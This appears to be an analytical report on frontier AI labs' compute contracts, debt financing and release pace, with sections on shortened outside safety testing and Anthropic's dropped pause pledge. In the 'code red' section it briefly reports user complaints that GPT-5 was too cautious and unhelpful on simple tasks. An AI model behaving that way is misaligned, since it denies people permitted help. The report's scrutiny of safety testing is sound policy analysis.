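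These deals support Altman's argument that a lab can resell spare capacity, at least during a shortage. They also add credibility to Friar's claim that OpenAI's equipment had multiplied in value. SpaceX apparently expected the shortage to last. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Musk as writing that the short initial term "was our request, not Anthropic's". A short term makes sense for an owner who may want the chips back or hopes to charge more later.

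### What the late capacity cost

The maximum value of the SpaceX arrangement kept growing, to $84.5 billion by September (龙, *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*) and $120.5 billion by October. Payments were due to reach as much as $3.1 billion a month from December, or about $37 billion a year, which is nearly as much as Anthropic's entire annualised compute spending in the third quarter.

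SpaceX disclosed that a single unnamed customer provided 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue. People familiar with the matter identified the customer as Anthropic (黄, 2026, *SpaceX"神秘大客户"揭晓*). SpaceX's revenue that quarter was $14.6 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), so the customer paid about $5.0 billion. Anthropic spent the same amount on short-term compute that quarter, so SpaceX probably supplied almost all of that expensive short-term capacity.

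Anthropic could afford it. Its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million also included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. By its own adjusted measure, which also excludes share-based pay, its operating margin fell from 19 percent to 15 percent.

Anthropic paid high prices on some longer contracts too. In August 2026, it agreed to pay the cloud companies Lambda and Nscale $80 billion over six years for at least 460 megawatts. If the companies deliver only the minimum, that is $29 billion a year per gigawatt, about twice the top of the range Amodei had given Patel six months earlier.

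### Did Anthropic buy too little?

Anthropic's spending plans grew substantially during the year. In December 2025, it told investors it would spend $180 billion on rented servers through 2029, an average of $45 billion a year. In September 2026, The Information counted $517 billion of deals. Comparing these totals is a poor way to measure the change, because the second also included chips and data centre leases and covered about ten years, so its yearly average was only slightly higher. Payments due soon are a better guide. Anthropic must pay $451.6 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year, more than twice the yearly average in the December plan.

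Anthropic made some of its large deals before demand surged. In November 2025, it promised to spend at least $30 billion with Microsoft and announced a $50 billion building programme with the cloud company Fluidstack. Anthropic was therefore already buying heavily when Amodei accused unnamed rivals of recklessness the following month. Most of its other large deals came after the surge, including purchases of several gigawatts of Google's chips in April and 2 GW of AMD's in July.

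OpenAI was right that Anthropic had too little compute in the spring of 2026, but calling this a strategic mistake assumes that Anthropic could have foreseen the surge. In August 2025, Anthropic forecast that it would earn at most $26 billion in 2026, but it had already earned $33.2 billion by the end of September.

Anthropic hasn't published how much more it paid for the compute it rented late than an early order would have cost. If it paid twice as much, ordering early would have saved $2.5 billion in the third quarter. But to have the capacity ready in time, Anthropic would have had to commit in the first half of 2025 to paying about $10 billion a year, or $50 billion over a five-year contract, when its run rate was still well below $10 billion. If its run rate had only tripled each year, from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $9 billion at the end of 2026, the contract's annual payment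 would have exceeded its 2026 revenue.

The calculation leaves out customers who gave up on Claude, and nobody has published a reliable count of them. A very large number would strengthen OpenAI's case, but that is unlikely because Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's in the same quarter that OpenAI called Anthropic's caution a misstep.

### OpenAI's changing forecasts

In August 2026, OpenAI forecast that it would spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030, up from $665 billion earlier in the year. Both totals look much smaller than the original $1.4 trillion mainly because they cover fewer years.

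| Figure | What it covers | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | Infrastructure over about eight years | $175bn |
| $665bn | Forecast compute spending through 2030 | About $133bn |
| About $750bn | Forecast compute spending through 2030 | About $150bn |

The two forecasts appear to measure the same thing, because Parekh and 龙 both present $750 billion as an update of $665 billion. OpenAI therefore raised its forecast by about 13 percent. 中财网 describes the $750 billion as commitments that run to the end of 2029, which would average about $188 billion a year, but the earlier accounts agree on 2030. Both forecasts include spending that OpenAI could still cancel.

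OpenAI dropped projects in Britain and Texas in the spring, but it did not cut back for long. It mostly changed where it would build and who would pay. In August, the month its weak second-quarter results leaked, it leased a 10 GW data centre campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to a report Wheatley links to.

### OpenAI's uneven year

OpenAI's revenue rose only 18 percent in the second quarter. The company told investors privately that growth had sped up since it launched new models in July, but gave no numbers. Its later results support the claim. Revenue rose about 50 percent in the third quarter, and the run rate rose 77 percent to nearly $50 billion.

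That run rate alarmed investors when the Financial Times reported it in October, because the press had put the figure at $68 billion two months earlier. The $18 billion gap came from a difference in accounting, not from lost business. In *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, Wheatley (2026) explains that the higher figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partners, which made it easier to compare with Anthropic's, while the lower figure was net.

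The next report was worse for OpenAI, putting its revenue run rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly where it had been two months before and 20 percent below its internal target. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's explanation that the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model was at least partly to blame. Google and Amazon, meanwhile, had released well-received models. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

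If its run rate stayed flat at $50 billion a year, OpenAI would earn about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third, because sales were still rising for much of the summer. Its 2026 revenue would be about $35 billion. That is above the $30 billion projection Warren cited in January, so demand was stronger than the company had expected at the start of the year, though it fell short of later targets.

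OpenAI's costs grew as well. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter and expected to use up $45 billion of cash over the year, more than it had planned. A source told Fortune that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would last almost three years at $45 billion a year, but OpenAI plans to increase its spending. It was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and valuation it wanted.

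### Did OpenAI promise too much?

Amodei's example of overextension was a company that needs $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI was at $20 billion at the start of 2026. At a steady growth rate, it would have needed to reach about $40 billion by the end of November 2026 to be on track for $200 billion by the end of 2028, or about $57 billion to get there by the end of 2027. It reached $50 billion, which is between the two, so a year of results has not shown that OpenAI's plans were impossible.

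Amodei's warning that revenue might come late has held up better. OpenAI missed its target by a fifth within months of raising its spending forecast, and investors became harder to persuade just as it needed more money. Two months without growth are a mild version of the problem, and OpenAI may start growing again long before its largest bills are due.

Anthropic now faces the same danger. It must pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. It can get through a weak year because it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and then raised about $81 billion by listing its shares.

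If compute continues to cost 58 cents for each dollar of revenue, Anthropic will need about $200 billion of annual revenue, three times its recent pace, to support the payments due from late 2027 to 2030, which average $117 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside the company's stated total. Anthropic told investors that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments and that it expects its growth rate to decline. Its contracts therefore require about as much revenue as Amodei's example of overextension did, but Anthropic has two or three more years to earn it.

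## Who pays if demand falls short?

If customers spend less than Anthropic and OpenAI expect, cloud companies, chipmakers and lenders will bear some of the losses. How much each would lose depends on the contracts, and Anthropic disclosed many of their terms in its S-1 in October and November 2026.

### What Anthropic must pay, and when

Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are the hardest to escape. If Anthropic used only $80 billion of computing under its $110 billion contract with Amazon, it would still owe the other $30 billion.

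| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to mid-2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for any block of capacity it fails to deliver |
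| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | May 2026 to 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

Sean calculates that the three cloud minimums would cost about $34 billion a year if Anthropic paid them evenly.

The SpaceX agreements are much easier to leave. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic could leave one by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May if it gives notice as soon as it can. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, it would pay less than $19 billion from December to May, under a sixth of the maximum. SpaceX has the same right to leave, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). If SpaceX used it, Anthropic could lose the chips before its long-term capacity was ready.

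Other contracts may never take full effect. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic reported on 2 November came from arrangements that include termination rights or depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, buildings or permits. The cloud company Nscale, for example, has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money it needs, and $34.9 billion of the commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its facility.

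Conditions like these protect Anthropic when a supplier can't deliver. They help less when customers leave, because a supplier that has its financing and permits can still hold Anthropic to the contract.

The flexibility also comes mostly in later years. Only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion Anthropic expected to pay in the year to September 2027 was conditional or open to termination. The $213.8 billion therefore seems to exclude the SpaceX agreements, which could cost more than $4.3 billion in two months.

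### What outsiders know about OpenAI's terms

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but its audited 2025 accounts became public through a leak to the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reports that OpenAI had $34 billion in costs and $13.07 billion in revenue, and that nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft.

Those accounts show what OpenAI paid, but not what it would owe if it used less. For that, outsiders have to rely mostly on the backlog its suppliers report, which is the value of contracts signed but not yet delivered. A backlog is weak evidence of a binding promise because, as Sean points out, most of it can shrink if the customer slows down. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum makes up about 19 percent of Amazon's cloud backlog, and outsiders only know it is binding because Anthropic published the terms.

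Rolfes's total of more than $1.15 trillion in OpenAI obligations is a poor guide to what OpenAI would owe if demand fell short. The company's minimum payments, cancellation fees and any third-party guarantees are mostly still private.

### How investors lent $34.5 billion against Anthropic's rent

The investment firm Apollo (2026) announced in June that it was leading the loan for Anthropic's Google chips. Epoch AI explains how the $34.5 billion deal works.

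AI XPV Platform, the separate company that owns the chips, leases more than a gigawatt of them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the company's loan, and the racks of chips serve as collateral if Anthropic stops paying. Because one company holds the lease, the racks and the debt, lenders can see what they are lending against, and Broadcom can limit how much it guarantees.

The debt has three classes. The lenders provide the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, so the debt grows roughly in step with the equipment that secures it. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

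| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 percentage point above Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

B lenders earn 2.75 percentage points more than A2 lenders because they are repaid later and have no guarantee. If A2 lenders had demanded the same rate, annual interest would have been $660 million higher. Broadcom's guarantee accounts for only part of that difference, since A2 lenders are also repaid before B lenders.

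### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Sale proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders. Broadcom then covers what they are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. B lenders receive money from the sale only after the A1 and A2 lenders are repaid in full.

The table shows the losses if Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding. It leaves out unpaid interest and the cost of the sale. The actual debt would probably be smaller, because Anthropic will have repaid some of the early loans before the last racks arrive.

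| The racks sell for | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32bn | Nothing | Nothing | $2.5bn |
| $15bn | $15bn | Nothing | $4.5bn |
| $0.5bn | $29bn | $0.5bn | $4.5bn |

Broadcom therefore bears most of the loss if the chips lose much of their value. They are most likely to do so in a general slump, when other labs would also be selling chips and Broadcom's own sales would be falling. According to Zinner, Broadcom has also offered Anthropic credit specifically for its rent. Forlini puts Broadcom's potential financing at $42 billion. If Anthropic borrowed from Broadcom to pay the rent and later defaulted, Broadcom could lose money on both the loan and the guarantee.

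The buildings have separate loans. Developers borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres, which Fluidstack rents and makes available to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with that support, the loan for one site, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75 percent interest. Epoch AI attributes this rate to risks such as construction delays and the limits on Google's promise. Fluidstack's lease there lasts at least ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the chips, so the building will probably need new chips before the lease ends.

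If Anthropic failed, Google's shares in it would fall in value, and Google might never receive the minimum cloud payments and could have to support Fluidstack's rent. Amazon has made $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they mature, it can recover some of the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under other agreements.

### Long bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic has benefited from fixed payments so far. In the first half of 2025, the company spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure. A year later it spent 55 percent of its revenue, because revenue had grown faster than the cost of the capacity it had ordered. If revenue falls, the fixed payments will take up a larger share of it.

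Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it very little compared with what it expects to pay out, and many can leave at short notice. The $10.8 billion of revenue it had under contract at the end of June would cover less than two months of the $70.7 billion it now expects to pay in the year to September 2027. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to Reuters' account of a draft prospectus, cited in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026).

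Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch. Kahn reports that it offers businesses lower prices if they commit to minimum spending for several years, with no right to cancel. These contracts make its income more reliable but reduce what it earns on each sale.

Anthropic would bear the first losses itself. Its costs other than compute were about $23 billion a year, excluding the unusual charge for employee donations. If those costs held steady and revenue stayed at the third-quarter pace of about $68 billion a year, Anthropic would fall about $26 billion short in the first year. The annual shortfall would be about $72 billion from late 2027, when its compute payments will average $117 billion a year. Its cash, investments, available credit and money from its share sale come to about $228 billion, which would last until about mid-2030. If revenue halved, these funds would run out in spring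 2029.

This rough estimate assumes that Anthropic pays for all its conditional capacity, and it counts employees' share-based pay as a cash expense, so the money could last longer. It could also run out sooner if lenders withdrew credit. But on these assumptions, shareholders would absorb losses for years before Anthropic's lenders lost anything.

Anthropic can't rely on its suppliers for much more money if demand falls short. Google has offered up to $20 billion in further financing through 2030, but access depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer some of the money if Anthropic misses its targets. Amazon's offer of up to $15 billion depends on capacity milestones instead, so a fall in sales wouldn't block it directly.

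### Do fixed payments speed up releases?

Delaying a model costs a lab more if it must pay for its capacity regardless of use. In the newsvendor example, a dollar of sales needed 50 cents of capacity. A lab that delays a new model by two months loses $1 billion of sales if the model would have brought in $6 billion a year. If the lab hasn't yet ordered the capacity, it saves $500 million, so the delay costs $500 million. If it has already signed a take-or-pay contract, the delay costs the full $1 billion, twice as much, though the contract makes the model no safer.

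The idea that infrastructure commitments lead developers to release models sooner is an inference from the contracts. Anthropic has admitted that its commitments require rapid growth, which shows that it is under pressure to sell, but not that it has released a model earlier than planned. Google's financing comes closer to direct evidence because it rewards Anthropic for reaching revenue targets, and delaying a model could make those targets harder to reach.

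Fixed payments could also make it more expensive to enforce safety rules. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If Anthropic cut off all those customers, it would lose that revenue but still owe most of its compute bill.

The pressure to release a new model should be weak when a lab has no spare capacity. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's chips were busy, so running a new model would have left fewer chips for its existing ones. A lab with idle chips can release a new model, but it can also cut the price of the models it already sells or use the chips for research, though more research may bring the next model sooner.

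In November, Anthropic decided to hold back general releases of new frontier models, which suggests that large bills don't always lead to faster releases. But Anthropic had just raised about $81 billion from investors, and a lab with less cash might find it much harder to wait.

### What lenders and shareholders did in the autumn

On 25 October, Musk wrote on X that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. He expected many small cloud companies to fail or merge. SpaceX competes with those companies to rent out capacity, so Musk had an interest in making them look unreliable.

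The next day, banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced another $63 billion of financing for chips that Anthropic will lease. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) states that Broadcom supports the part of the debt with first claim on the equipment. The deal doesn't contradict Musk, because Broadcom has other businesses and lenders are relying partly on its credit. The announcement gave no interest rates, so it is unclear whether lenders wanted more compensation for the risk than in June.

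In early November, Anthropic also warned prospective shareholders that if financing for its suppliers became unavailable or more expensive, its capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered."

Shareholders had already begun to worry about growth. After Anthropic said at a private meeting in October that its sales growth was slowing, some potential investors expected the slowdown to limit the valuation the company sought, according to Weinberg's *Anthropic's Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation*. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* reported that the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent on 5 November. Reuters linked the fall to doubts about financing and the returns on AI spending, but also to fears that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value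 over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

Two weeks after the sell-off, Anthropic's shares still sold for $83, according to the Associated Press, which was more than the $70 to $78 that EconoTimes had reported the company planned to charge. They rose 17 percent on the first day and fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45 percent above that price, according to Fortune. These swings are weak evidence of the risk of default, because shareholders were also betting on how fast Anthropic would grow. Interest rates on the labs' debt would be better evidence, but the rates that Epoch AI published are from before the sell-off.

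### Is financing the limit on growth?

In August, Epoch AI argued that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on how much compute the labs could add. Investors had lent or promised nearly $50 billion, including $4.5 billion supplied without Broadcom's backstop, for a building program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same arrangement to finance more than 20 GW for leading labs by the end of 2028 (Broadcom, 2026). Epoch AI names OpenAI as one of those labs.

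Critics such as Warren, who accused OpenAI's partners of borrowing on its behalf, argue that this kind of financing moves the risk without reducing it. The Broadcom deal supports their view, since its backstop covers 87 percent of the debt. Epoch AI's argument could still be right, because suppliers may be taking on much of the risk while lenders provide all the money the labs need.

The two views conflict more at a larger scale. If 20 GW cost as much per gigawatt as Anthropic's first deal, the debt would be up to $690 billion, and Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion of it to cover the same share. Lenders would have reason to doubt a promise that large, especially if several labs could default in the same slump. Borrowing might then be limited by how much risk Broadcom could credibly take on, unless lenders became willing to rely on the labs alone.

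Epoch AI expects later deals to be larger and cheaper as investors see the labs make their payments. That could happen, but Anthropic's first racks only began to arrive in 2026, and its largest bills come after September 2027. So far, investors have been willing to lend to the labs with little evidence of how reliably they will be repaid.

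## Does rivalry shorten safety testing before release?

A lab with large fixed costs always has a reason to release quickly, and a rival's launch can make that reason more urgent. Rival launches have changed what OpenAI works on and what Anthropic promises. It is harder to show that they have also shortened safety testing, because labs rarely publish how long they tested a model or when they originally planned to release it.

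### Releases are closer together

Labs release models more often than they used to. Segreto's *The Release Clock* reports that flagship models from seven labs came 38 days apart on average in 2023, 29 days apart in 2024 and 14 days apart in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the same labs released 23, or about one every eight days. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) covers ten labs and more of their smaller models, which is why its intervals are shorter. Totals depend heavily on what counts as a release, and the 123 entries in Evertune's *AI Model Release Tracker* include a button for saving Google's AI search summaries.

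Tunguz found that the major labs' release rate had been flat since November 2025, and that the median gap between large improvements in the best benchmark score was about three and a half months. Many releases are therefore fairly small improvements, which may need less testing.

The table gives the intervals between some of the main releases. Where a version came in between, the interval covers two steps.

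| Developer | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | GPT-5.1 (12 November 2025) | 97 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025) | 29 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February 2026) | 56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 (23 April 2026), after GPT-5.4 | 77 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026), after GPT-5.6 | 133 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 73 |
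| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026), after Opus 4.7 | 112 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) | Fable 5.2 (9 November 2026) | 69 |
| Google | Gemini 3 (18 November 2025) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February 2026) | 93 |

Some developers released models within days of a rival. According to S&P Global (2026), Gemini 3 prompted a rapid series of announcements. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5.2 after its shortest interval in the table. Anthropic and OpenAI released models on the same day, 5 February 2026, and again two days apart in September.

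With so many releases, some would fall on the same day by chance. If the seven labs had released their 23 models on random weekdays in the first half of 2026, which had 129 weekdays, about two of the 253 possible pairs of models would share a date. A coincidence between two particular labs is less likely. If each had released five models, the expected number of shared dates would be 25/129, or about 0.2. The launches of 5 February are therefore some evidence that one company was watching the other.

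They are much weaker evidence about testing. A lab can finish testing a model, keep it ready and announce it when a rival does.

### OpenAI's code red

The best-documented reaction to a rival's launch is the "code red" that Altman declared on 1 December 2025. His memo to staff called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Goldman (2025) attributed the code red to Gemini 3 and to growing competition from Anthropic and Meta. Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier.

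OpenAI's code red was a response to problems with ChatGPT's quality as well as to Google's launch. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reports that OpenAI had already declared a code orange over ChatGPT's quality, the middle of its three emergency levels (yellow, orange and red). Users had complained that GPT-5 was cold, too cautious and less helpful with simple tasks.

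To free up people, Altman postponed work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI planned to return to these projects later (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Altman also told staff that a new reasoning model would arrive the following week and already outperformed Gemini 3. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

This is strong evidence that a rival's product can change a lab's priorities within two weeks, but it doesn't show that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 less. The postponed projects that reporters named were all commercial. A model due within days must also have been nearly finished when Altman wrote, so the code red could have affected only the last stage before release. Outside testers usually get access during that stage, though, and the fullest list of published figures for how long they had doesn't include one for GPT-5.2.

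### How long outside testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI accepted that testing took less time but denied that it was less thorough, saying its evaluations had become more efficient, partly through automated tests.

Figures on outside testing are a partial check. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, compiles them from the labs' and evaluators' own documents. An AI model did much of the research, which miclchen spot-checked, and the list covers only models with a disclosed testing duration.

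| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks by METR's account |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
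| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023, and testers of GPT-4o had roughly two and a half months in 2024. Those periods cover whole testing programmes, while most of the later figures are for a single evaluator, so testing time has probably fallen less than it appears to have. It has shown no steady trend since early 2025. OpenAI gave METR more time with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5, and Anthropic gave the shortest period in the table.

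Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. GPT-5 came closest to this, as METR received a first version 20 weekdays before release, though it spent about 15 of them on the evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch, often only through the same programming interface that customers use.

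If competition shortened these testing periods, they should be shortest when a rival is about to release something. The table doesn't show this clearly. Neither OpenAI nor Google launched a new flagship within six weeks of Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet the UK institute had less than a week to test it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out the day after Gemini 3, but METR had two weeks to test it. The institute began testing Opus 4.5 five days before Google launched Gemini 3, so Anthropic wasn't reacting to that launch when it set the start date, although it may have expected one. Only Opus 4.6 fits the prediction well, because it was tested for three working days and a competing model came out the same day. Nine models are too few to establish whether competition shortens testing, and a lab may feel hurried even when no rival launch is close.

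The short testing periods limited what testers could find out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and is unrelated to the investment firm Apollo, received a first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and a second two days later. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Anthropic said it had arranged outside testing of Sonnet 4.5 on "fairly short notice".

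*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that in a few days, testers can use simple prompts to find obvious weaknesses and get a rough idea of what a model can do. With several weeks, they can put in many more expert hours. But the lab may keep changing the model during those weeks, so testers sometimes examine a version that customers never receive.

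Longer testing just before release would also miss dangers that arise during development, as in the Hugging Face incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) therefore calls for embedded evaluators, though Apollo Research was preparing to become one.

### Late, missing and censored documents

A lab in a hurry can also release a model before documenting its safety. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report weeks later, with little detail. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a lab normally describes a model's tests and risks. OpenAI said the model was not at the frontier and didn't need one.

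Neither case proves that competition was to blame. A lab can write a report while it tests the model, so a late report may mean that the tests were late or only that the lab didn't prioritize the writing.

By 2026, the more important limits were on what outside evaluators could publish. METR (2026) disclosed that its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. METR had fairly deep access, though, and could test a version without the usual safeguards and read the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary users can't see.

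METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". By Anthropic's own account, then, rivalry reduced what the public learned. The motive is partly commercial and partly about safety, since Anthropic thinks faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous.

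Competition is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's reported decision to withhold Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before launch. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic launched the model to approved partners on 1 September 2026, and American organisations had access. The United States had temporarily banned foreigners from using the previous version in June, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity tests after its security controls failed. Either would explain the decision at least as well as a race with OpenAI, though a shortage of time is conceivable because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after the launch.

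### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

The clearest admission that competition weakened a safety rule concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which used to set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. The company promised to stop training a model or hold back its release if the model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to build or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

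Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause dangerous AI development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. The new policy's central argument is that if a careful lab stops alone, careless ones will set the pace.

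Anthropic had a second reason, which had little to do with rivals. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive to decide that the model hadn't. Some of the promised safeguards may also have been unattainable. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, considers the highest security standard impossible at present. Pressure from competitors is a more flattering explanation than a promise the company couldn't keep, so Kaplan's reason shouldn't be taken as the full explanation.

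The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 the company broadened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or would soon pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund, AI governance researchers at GovAI, say that Anthropic nevertheless let people believe the pledge was binding. In 2026 Anthropic mainly changed its starting point, from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them to weaker ones that it promises to strengthen in certain circumstances.

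Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version in force since July 2026, describes three such circumstances.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at this level has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and delay until it does |
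| A competitor has a much better safeguard that costs no more | To make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first two apply only to models that dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon reach that threshold. None of the three requires a delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when a race is most dangerous. The policy does say that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic added this in April to make clear that it remained free to pause, though it could do so without a policy.

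Version 3.0 does make it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse without disclosing it. If the company justifies going ahead partly because other developers' models are dangerous anyway, it must say so in a published risk report and compare its safeguards with theirs. If that argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission.

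Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks that with this change Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, though he prefers abandoning them openly to breaking them quietly. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but warmed to it because the risk reports also cover models that only Anthropic's staff can use. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. They also note that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguard. The revision therefore shows that competition loosened a future obligation, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic cut any test short.

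### Rivals in other companies' rules

Like Anthropic, other labs have made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its 2025 framework, warning that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

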